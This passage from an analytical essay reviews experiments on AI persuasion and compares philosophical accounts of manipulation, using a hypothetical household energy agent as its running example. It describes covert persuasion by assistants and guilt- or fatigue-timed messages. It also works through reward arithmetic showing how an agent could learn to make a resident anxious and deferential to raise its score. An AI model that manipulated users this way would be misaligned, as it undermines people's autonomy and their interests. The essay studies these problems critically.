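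Bad tailoring had a clearer effect. Participants rated GPT-4.5's posts only 4.55 when the posts addressed the wrong kind of person. They did not rate human writers' posts lower for the same mismatch, perhaps because the writers relied less on the traits. An agent whose profile contains mistakes therefore has a reason to write more generally.

By far the largest test is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. First, they put the person's opinion and explanation of it into the model's instructions. Second, they trained models on conversations labelled with people's opinions, explanations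 and nine other facts, such as age and party. Third, they gave these data to a reward model, a second model that scores several possible replies so that the system can send the one most likely to persuade.

On average, personal data added 0.43 points to a shift of 8.5 points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point in any experiment. Other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
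|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.50 |

A city that wanted more influence over its residents would get further by changing how it trains and instructs the agent than by learning more about them. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so residents might end up with worse information.

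*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later traced AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it can deliver. The study matched AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI won by 4.1 points even after the debaters had practised against it. In an earlier round, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Keeping profiles away from agents would protect people's privacy but leave most of this persuasive power in place.

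*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring. It reports one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 people, and one on teachers expressing their views in class, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. All four moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did not do significantly better than the generic one. However, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so this result doesn't contradict the 0.43-point gain in the larger study.

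Pooling the published studies does not yet show how much tailoring adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found that models and people persuade about equally well. Only one of the 12 estimates involved tailoring, and it came from the GPT-4 debates.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

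Unlike age and party, a person's state changes from minute to minute during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through.

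While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensing data than when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 53 per cent of conversations with sensing and 26 per cent of those without. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points. The conversations after disclosure always came last, so boredom or practice may explain part of the drop.

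These effects are large, but it is unclear whether they came from reading people correctly. With sensing on, the model had both the data and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. With sensing off, it had neither. In an earlier check, judges rarely saw adaptation to emotion in replies written with the instructions alone, which suggests that the data mattered. But nobody tested whether random numbers in place of the data would have worked as well. The model also asked fewer questions with sensing on, and it may simply have sounded more sure of itself.

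A household agent connected to a smartwatch could receive similar signals all day. The resident can hardly withhold her pulse while she wears the watch, though she could withhold a remark in a chat.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Many of the experiments above put people into conversations designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an everyday assistant tries to influence people during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image tools, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the trial began. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences, written by their usual assistant, to make switching easier.

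The researchers then assigned people at random to three groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Another had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third kept the ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert assistant moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, but a more sensitive measure combining three questions detected a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

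The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, so their figure overstates the lasting effect. In the large British study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, about 8 of the 21 points would remain, which is still far more than 1 point.

Much of the difference arose because the covert assistant had few chances to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it do so, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. The covert remarks also did little to persuade the people who saw them. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in an open one. People whose interests gave the assistant more chances to raise the policy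 had more than twice as many of these conversations but were no more persuaded.

Some people noticed the persuasion, and those in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, so a company would risk losing customers for a small effect. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

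The trial doesn't measure how much personalisation adds, because people in every group could bring their preferences with them. It suggests that familiarity and some personal context are not enough to make passing remarks persuasive. Basic income came up in about 3 per cent of the covert group's conversations. The household agent has better opportunities to persuade, because the resident asks about heating, meals and trains most evenings and the agent can give its advice openly.

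### Five days with a personalised adviser

Few experiments have followed tailoring over more than one conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI adviser about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the adviser remembered earlier conversations. Another had a summary of a long survey covering personality, life events and habits. A third had no information about the person. The adviser's task was to help people, not to persuade them of a position.

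People noticed the tailoring, but it did not make them feel closer to the adviser or find it more useful. After the first day, people with either personalised version were less willing to follow its advice than people with the plain one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an adviser that seems to know someone too soon may feel presumptuous. However, the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may be the cause. Over the week, people in all three groups became more willing to follow advice, and willingness rose fastest in the group whose adviser had the survey.

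One exploratory result suggests the opposite. In a final task, people whose adviser had memory accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions than people with the plain version did, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers looked at many outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the agent knew | Outcome | Compared with | Effect of tailoring |
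|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six survey facts | Opinion after a ten-minute debate | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds up 48.7%, possibly chance |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of ten cents given | Generic posts | None clear |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | The same | The same | Generic posts | Up 2.6 points |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion, reasons, up to nine other facts | Opinion after a chat | Models without the data | Up 0.43 points |
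| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and beliefs | Opinion after one message | A generic message | None clear |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Rated persuasiveness | No data or instructions to adapt | Up 1.42 on a seven-point scale |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A long survey, or earlier chats | Readiness to follow advice over five days | An adviser without the data | Lower at first |

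Much of the disagreement comes from what the tailored message is compared with. Tailoring looks powerful beside a human debater, a mismatched text or, as in the Beijing dormitories, a usage report with no advice in it, but weak beside a good generic message from the same model. Even that last comparison may hide some of the value of knowing a person, because a chatbot without her profile still adapts to what she says. If she complains about her bills, it can talk about money. The experiments with conversations therefore measure what a profile adds beyond what the person reveals while talking.

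The type of data matters too. Someone's age and party are weak predictors of which argument about school uniforms will convince her, and people in different groups may respond similarly to the same argument. Park and colleagues got their best results from profiles built around the specific question, while some general summaries of a user's history did worse than no profile. A person's responses to past appeals are the most direct evidence of what will work next, but the early trials of persuasion profiles did not compare messages based on those profiles with messages from a modern language model.

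Results also vary with the outcome measured, but not in a consistent direction. In the headset study, ratings of the chatbot moved more than opinions did. In the second donation experiment, tailored posts raised more money when results for GPT-4.5 and human writers were combined, although participants did not rate GPT-4.5's tailored posts as more persuasive. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

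Chance is another explanation. A trial needs about 770 people in each group to be likely to detect a rise from 20 to 26 per cent in the share of people who act, and about 25,600 in each group to detect a rise from 20 to 21 per cent. Small trials will usually miss a small gain, and those that detect one will tend to overestimate it.

On present evidence, a short list of facts about a person probably adds little to a capable model's ability to influence them. That conclusion covers brief encounters and profiles that contain little information, whereas a household agent would interact with a person for longer and have a more detailed profile of them.

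### Profiles built over months

After a winter of conversations, the agent would know that the resident flies to see her mother, what she can afford, which suggestions she has rejected and the reasons she gave. This could help in ways the experiments could not show. Most of them tested arguments, but a detailed profile also shows which actions are possible. If someone's shift starts at seven, a night-train timetable is useless to her, however well the message suits her personality. None of the experiments compared a message sent on a carefully chosen evening with the same message sent at a random time, so the value of timing over days or weeks is also unknown.

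Several things could make the effect smaller. A longer profile contains more mistakes, and the donation experiments suggest that people dislike messages written for somebody else. The resident may also learn to recognise the appeals the agent uses most and discount them. After a few weeks the agent may already have the few facts that matter, so collecting data for more months would reduce her privacy and add almost nothing to the agent's influence.

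A good test would give two groups of residents the same agent for several months and let both groups ask it questions. The agent could use everything it had learned about residents in one group, but would send the other group the best advice the operator had found for residents in general. The researchers would compare meter readings, and keep comparing them for some time after the messages stopped. They would need thousands of homes, because the gain may be small and household energy use varies widely. Companies that run assistants with memory already hold such profiles, while outside researchers have to build their own assistant or ask users to donate their data.

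## When tailored influence is manipulation

A trial of that kind would show how much energy a profile helps to save. It would not show whether the messages were manipulative, because that depends on what changed the resident's mind, and a meter records only that she turned her heating down.

Philosophers agree that an agent manipulates someone if it invents an illness in her family to stop her flying, and that it doesn't if it tells her the price of a ticket. They disagree about the cases in between, where everything the agent says is true but it has used what it knows about her to decide what to say and when.

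### Four messages

Suppose the household agent sends the resident one of these messages.

- The saving message: on a Saturday morning, the agent tells her that heating the empty house costs her $20 a month. The figure is right.
- The guilt message: on another Saturday morning, the agent wants her to take the night train on her next visit. It could mention the fare or the emissions. But it has inferred that she feels guilty about worrying her mother, so it writes only that her mother lies awake the night before she flies. This is true, and the resident mentioned it herself in March.
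- The late message: the agent sends the same sentence about her mother at eleven at night after a long shift, because she agrees to more when she is tired.
- The announced message: the agent sends that sentence at the same late hour and adds that it chose this fact because she feels guilty, and this hour because she is tired.

### Five accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The main harm is to her autonomy, because she can take someone's attempt to make her feel guilty into account, like any other fact, only if she knows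 about it. The resident can read the guilt message, but she will probably assume that her mother was mentioned because of the trip, so the tactic is hidden from her. In the announced message, the tactic is not hidden. On this view, someone who gives in to a guilt trip she recognises either couldn't resist it, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted it and gave in to a bad reason.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones that matter for her decision. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is afraid of losing her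 job. While she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of possible lay-offs so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her fear is reasonable, but it isn't relevant to the decision about the holidays.

The guilt message is harder to judge because her mother's sleepless night does have something to do with flying. Noggle measures the ideal by what the influencer believes, just as a person lies only if she thinks her statement is false. The message is therefore a kind of counsel if the city sincerely thinks the resident gives her mother's worry too little weight, but manipulation if it thinks the worry is minor and wants it to dominate her decision. Secrecy is irrelevant on this account, and Noggle's examples of manipulation include Satan openly tempting Christ to break his fast.

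In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk of Delft University of Technology defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method without regard to whether it will reveal to that person any reasons they have for doing so. This definition requires neither secrecy nor an intention to mislead. Klenk first called the disregard "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he changed the word to "indifference", because people took "careless" to mean lazy and many manipulators plan with great care.

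Surprisingly, Klenk's account implies that the saving message can be manipulative even though it gives the resident a good reason. It is manipulative if the agent chose it only because tests showed that it saved the most energy, and would have sent a picture of a sad polar bear if that had worked better. Klenk can accept this because he uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral term. By his definition, parents often manipulate small children who can't yet follow reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible.

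Benn and Lazar give a sufficient condition for manipulation, not a full definition. Influence is manipulation if it changes someone's behaviour by undermining her decision-making power, which is roughly her ability to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals, given her beliefs. An influencer can do this by exploiting her emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts. Casinos do it covertly when they leave clocks out of their gaming rooms. Influencers can also do it openly, because many of these weaknesses affect people even when they know about them.

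Benn and Lazar argue that manipulation wrongs a person by undermining her autonomy and by treating her as a subordinate. They consider it more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when she ends up with a much worse option than she would otherwise have chosen. By this standard, a single tailored message will usually be a minor wrong, because tailoring has added little to persuasion in most experiments.

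The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. Sunstein does not require manipulation to be hidden, although he thinks it usually is.

### Where the accounts disagree

None of these philosophers discusses the household agent, so the table applies their definitions to it.

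| Account | Saving message | Guilt message | Late message | Announced message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | No | Yes, unless she sees why the agent chose it | Yes | No |
| Noggle | No | Only if the city wants her to give the worry more weight than it thinks right | Yes, unless the city thinks she judges better when tired | Same as the late message |
| Klenk | Only if the agent would have sent anything that worked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
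| Benn and Lazar | No | Yes, if guilt stops her choosing what serves her goals | Yes, if tiredness does | Yes, if it still works |
| Sunstein | No | Partly | Yes | Less than the late message |

The accounts come closest to agreement on the late message, because the agent chose the hour when the resident would think least clearly. They differ more on the guilt message, although all of them accept that a true message can be manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone can manipulate a traveller out of boarding a plane by telling him about real plane crashes.

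The sharpest disagreement is over whether an announced message can be manipulative. Klenk argues against the view that manipulation must be hidden, using an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. Janice may see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also treat guilt trips as a problem case for this view, although they regard covertness as a good proxy for manipulation in general.

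Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice. If manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has done nothing differently. Customers who could have spotted the trick would seem partly to blame for falling for it. Governments might also conclude that they should train the public to notice tricks, which is often easier than restraining the people who use them. Supporters of the hidden-influence account could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough to make it manipulation. That would cover the failed salesman, but not Janice's father, who doesn't try to hide anything.

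Klenk seems to be right. A resident who gave in to the announced message at eleven would still have a legitimate complaint the next morning, even though the agent had told her what it was doing. The agent didn't coerce her, because she could have kept her flight without penalty.

She might have a complaint even if the night train was the better choice. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the work of Massimo Renzo, who holds that a manipulator can get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The train may be cheaper and give her time to read, but if she takes it only to stop feeling guilty, those advantages play no part in her decision.

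### Nagging

Suppose instead that the agent asks every evening for three weeks whether she has booked the train yet. The question contains nothing false and hides nothing. Some philosophers count this as manipulation because it puts pressure on her without forcing her. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs the drug but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who discuss pressure regard it as one form of manipulation among several.

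Repetition can also wear down a person's resistance until she agrees to something that doesn't reflect her considered values, a possibility that the philosopher Michael Cholbi has raised. Nagging takes a person time and risks a quarrel, but software can repeat a question indefinitely with almost no effort from its operator. The operator would therefore need to limit repetition even if every message were honest and open.

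### If nobody meant it

An agent that learns by trial which appeals work could arrive at the late message without anyone having thought of it. The developers may have thought only about finding effective messages, and the city only about emissions. This is a problem for Noggle's account, which Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes as "influencer-centered". A simple learning program has no view about how much guilt is appropriate, so it can't try to make the resident feel more than that. Noggle's account therefore implies that nobody has manipulated her, even though she has gone through what a manipulated person goes through.

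Carroll and colleagues focus on systems whose designers did not intend them to manipulate anyone. They describe manipulation using four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | The late message |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does influencing her behaviour or state of mind increase the reward the system receives in training? | Yes, if a booked train counts as success |
| Intent | Can the system be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective? | Yes, if it writes at eleven because it predicts a booking |
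| Covertness | How far is she unaware of the way the system is trying to change her? | She sees the sentence but not why it came at that hour |
| Harm | Would she have been better off without the message? | It depends on what she would have done otherwise |

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to separate accidents from patterns, without implying that the software has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible for what they build. A learning agent sends some messages as experiments, and the first late message might be one of these. If the agent keeps writing at eleven because those messages lead to bookings, the timing is no longer an accident.

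One of the tests they review, by Henry Ashton, draws on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The household agent could have written at noon, and it can see her bookings in her calendar. It predicts from its record that late messages work, and it counts each booking as a success. It therefore meets all four conditions if a statistical prediction counts as foresight.

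Another approach, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from work by Zachary Kenton and others, is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts. The city could simulate a resident who agrees to things at noon and refuses them at night. If the agent moved its messages to noon, it had been choosing the hour for its effect on her. An agent that wrote at eleven at night only because its weekly reports were ready then would keep writing at that hour.

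Passing these tests shows that a system aims to influence people, but that aim is not always objectionable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software would be useless if it did not aim to change what students believe about maths, and students can consent to that. Intent to influence therefore counts as manipulation only when combined with something else, such as covertness or harm.

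Harm is hard to establish because it requires guessing how the resident's winter would have gone without the agent. Comparing her with how she was before the message doesn't work, since people change anyway, often for the better. The city might point out that the train saved her money, and she might reply that she missed an evening with her mother because of it.

If the software has no intentions of its own, some person or organisation may still be responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for the intention in the designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a human can manipulate someone without knowing it, if they aim at a result and are reckless about how they get it.

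Baron's description fits the city, which chose the goal, let the software find the means and did not check what the software found. Klenk's account also fits, because an operator that looks only at kilowatt-hours is indifferent to whether its messages show residents any reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. So software can manipulate people without anyone having planned the tactic, and the operator that let it choose tactics freely is responsible.

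### Disclosing the author and disclosing the tactic

Disclosing who wrote a message may not clear an operator of the charge of manipulation, because the operator can still leave out why a particular person received it.

The best evidence on telling people who wrote a message comes from Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the arguments moved participants' support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

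The AI label made almost no difference to how persuasive the argument was. The views of people who saw it moved 0.11 points more than those of people who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. They moved 1.04 points less than those of people who thought a human expert had written the argument, which could also be chance. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6 per cent of those who saw it believed it. Labels also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it. Among the characteristics the researchers tested, only age made a difference, with older participants reacting less favourably when the label named an AI than when it named a human.

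The study appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2026 (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*), but the researchers collected the data in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. The trial could also have missed a small effect, because at the edge of the margin of error, the label would have removed nearly a fifth of the argument's influence. The arguments were factual, untailored and about subjects on which few people have firm views. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more for messages that sound personal.

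Earlier results conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one study in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI, and another in which people disliked AI-written vaccine messages once they knew the source. In a third, people rated messages matched to their personality about as persuasive whether or not they knew that AI had written them. These studies asked people to judge the messages, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. That difference may explain part of the conflict, because people can dislike a source and still accept its argument.

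Disclosing that an AI wrote a message hardly matters for the household agent, since the resident already knows she is talking to software. It matters much more when the argument relies on who supposedly wrote it, as when AI accounts on Reddit posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

Disclosing the tactic would tell the resident something new. Benn and Lazar think influence can be wrong, whether or not it counts as manipulation, when the influencer hides a fact that might make it less effective if known. They expect most people would refuse to go along with a message if they knew the operator had worked out which appeals they are susceptible to. The marketing research they cite is more mixed. Openly personalised advertisements worked better than secretly personalised ones when people trusted the brand, but people who didn't trust it resisted them. In the headset experiment, the chatbot's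 advantage in ratings also shrank after the researchers disclosed the sensing.

An operator could turn Benn and Lazar's idea into a test by attaching an honest explanation to each message and dropping any that then stopped working. Passing this test wouldn't prove that a tactic is harmless, because the weakness it exploits may be too strong for people to resist even when they understand the tactic. Klenk imagines Zaire, a marketer and expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

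It is also unclear how much an operator should disclose. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that it need not, because smokers can easily guess what the pictures are for. The influence would be hidden, however, if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. The resident would naturally assume that the agent mentioned her mother because they had been talking about the trip. By this standard, if the real reason was her guilt, the agent has to correct that assumption, but it doesn't have to explain the psychology.

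The timing of the disclosure also matters. The announced message explains the tactic when the resident is least able to use the explanation. If the agent had asked her on a Sunday afternoon whether it could use such appeals, she could have thought about it and refused. She might also have agreed, like the smoker who asks an agent to be blunt with her on Thursday. Disclosure can remove the wrong when it comes early enough for her to refuse and the operator accepts her answer. Sunstein treats openness and manipulation as separate matters. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) quotes a passage in which he writes that officials owe citizens transparency and also that "they should avoid manipulation".

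### Why teachers and doctors may tailor

Influence isn't manipulative just because someone has studied a person and chosen their words and timing to suit them, since good teachers and doctors do this too. A teacher may explain percentages to one pupil with football results and to another with the price of trainers, or leave a hard topic until the next day because a pupil is upset, without announcing any of it. A doctor whose patient keeps forgetting his blood-pressure tablets may skip the statistics and mention the grandson the patient hopes to see grow up.

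Tailoring can also help people reason. A resident who doesn't know what a kilowatt-hour is won't understand a message about saving 60 of them, but she will understand one about saving $20 a month. An agent that sent her every relevant fact about heating would bury the two that matter to her. A standard message is no more neutral, since its author also had a reader in mind, probably a typical one. A ban on tailoring would do the most harm to people unlike that reader, such as those who work nights, read slowly or speak another language at home.

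Emotional appeals can also be legitimate. Noggle points out that emotions direct attention to what matters, as fear does when a tornado is approaching. He doesn't think it is manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. The resident may never have considered how her flights affect her mother's sleep, and some guilt might be appropriate.

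Defenders of nudges add that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, but even if she gives both figures, one must come first. This is the weakest part of their case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival off to make him late for a job interview. Koralus also doubts that such influence is unavoidable in most choices, because many different wordings lead people to choose in roughly the same way on average. An operator can often find a wording that doesn't push people towards a particular option.

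The rest of the reply is convincing. Fitting a message to a person isn't manipulative in itself, and an account of manipulation has to distinguish the teacher from the agent that sends the late message.

Secrecy can't distinguish the acceptable cases from the manipulative ones, because the pupil doesn't know why her teacher chose a football example. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can still say that the teacher isn't manipulating the pupil, but only on the grounds that she doesn't exploit a vulnerability. Under Sunstein's account, the teacher clearly isn't manipulating the pupil, since the example makes the pupil think. The doctor's case is less clear under that account, because the doctor may be relying on the patient's love for his grandson to persuade him where reflection has not.

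Noggle's account can clear both the teacher and the doctor of manipulation, because the teacher wants the pupil to believe something true and the doctor thinks his patient takes the risk too lightly. However, it also clears anyone who sincerely holds a mistaken view, including an advertiser who believes that everyone needs his product. Outsiders would find it hard to check what an operator sincerely believes, and a program that learns only from data on electricity use has no beliefs to check.

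Klenk's account and Benn and Lazar's are more useful for judging an agent. On Klenk's account, the teacher cares whether football makes percentages clear, and would stop using it if the pupil were only memorising answers. On Benn and Lazar's account, the pupil ends the lesson better able to make her own decisions, for instance about a loan. An inspector could apply similar tests to the household agent by checking whether it would ever reject a message that worked but explained nothing. She could also ask residents a week later, when they were rested, why they had changed their plans and whether they still agreed with the decision.

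An agent rewarded only for energy saved would probably fail the first check, because it would choose between the $20 and the mother's sleepless night only by which saved more energy. A teacher paid only for correct answers would be in the same position if she could get them by frightening her pupils.

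## How an agent can learn to manipulate without being told to

A household agent can learn through training alone to manipulate a resident, for example by frightening her, without anyone deciding that it should. Training reinforces whatever raises the agent's score, and changing the resident may raise it more than helping her does. An objective that rewards the agent for changing the person instead of serving them contains an influence incentive.

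### When changing a person pays

Suppose the city scores the agent each day by the share of its suggestions that the resident accepts. If the agent looks for suggestions that fit her life, she accepts half of them, so it scores 0.5 a day. It could instead spend ten days making her anxious about waste and unsure of her own judgement. She finds this tiresome and accepts only a fifth of its suggestions, so it scores 0.2 a day during that time. After that she defers to it on most things, and it scores 0.9 a day.

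Over H days, where H is at least 10, serving her earns 0.5H. Shifting her earns

(10 × 0.2) + 0.9 × (H − 10) = 0.9H − 7

The horizon, H, is the number of days over which training adds up the reward. Shifting earns more total reward when 0.4H is greater than 7, so when H is more than 17.5 days.

| Horizon | Serving | Shifting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 17.5 days | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 30 days | 15 | 20 |
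| 90 days | 45 | 74 |

The agent can learn to change how the resident responds to suggestions without any theory of how she thinks. If training tries many courses of action on many residents and reinforces the courses that earn the highest total reward over 30 days, it will favour the ten-day campaign. The agent earns the same reward when she accepts a suggestion, whether she thought it was good or had stopped judging suggestions.

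A profile makes the incentive to manipulate stronger. Suppose the campaign works on only half of residents, and the agent goes back to serving the others after ten days. Its average total over H days is then 0.7H − 5, which is higher than the total from serving everyone throughout if H is more than 25. Over 30 days, the agent averages 16 with the campaign and 15 without it. If a profile let the agent tell in advance which residents would change, it could run the campaign on them alone and average 17.5.

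Some deployed systems already learn from a score of this general kind. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on its users' live responses. In online tests, this raised the time people spent in the app by 0.299 per cent, compared with 0.269 per cent when a separate model stood in for the users' reactions. The engineers preferred live responses partly because they thought a learning system can exploit a stand-in's flaws, whereas live responses reflect what users prefer. They may be right about the stand-in, but live responses also reflect any effect the recommender has had on users' preferences, and the test figures can't separate that effect from the preferences users already had.

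### Hidden incentives

A recommender can have an incentive to influence its users even if its designers score it only on accuracy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news service that predicts which articles people will click. The service can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict.

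In their terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learning method would not discover this. A system that learns only from today's clicks never learns how today's article affects next month's audience, so the incentive stays hidden. Designers may not realise they are relying on it staying hidden.

Krueger and colleagues built small tests to see what makes a program act on a hidden incentive. In one, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The researchers trained the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies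 their settings at random. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy was still trained only on its current reward, but the selection process favoured copies whose earlier moves had raised that reward.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for any short-term loss that brings a later gain by changing the surroundings, such as spending ten days irritating the resident. In a simulated news service, the same training method improved accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the make-up of the audience. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that articles always changed readers, so it can't show how large the effect would be in real life. It does show that changing the training method can enlarge the effect even when the scoring stays the same.

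Operators do something similar when they test several versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best results. If the city compared ten versions for three months and kept the one with the most accepted suggestions, it would be selecting for behavior that gets suggestions accepted over 90 days, even if each version learned only from one day to the next.

### Which self should count

An agent can be trained to give people what they want, but that goal is incomplete if the agent can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Ordinary training assumes that a person has one fixed reward function. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can earn different rewards under different values of θ, and the AI's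 actions can change θ. Anyone adding up the rewards therefore has to choose which value of θ to use.

In the main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but he scores it at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob scores each step according to his preferences at that step, the system loses 100 once and gains 100 each time afterwards, so converting him is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps. The original Bob would never want this, but the converted Bob would always want it, even if he later stopped believing the theories.

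Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can change once and not change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. In the resident's case, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.5 without it.

The numbers alone don't show that the influence is bad. The resident's figures would also fit an agent that spent ten dull days teaching her how her boiler works, and she then accepted nine in ten of its suggestions because she could see that they were right. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind the same mathematics can make objectionable influence look desirable.

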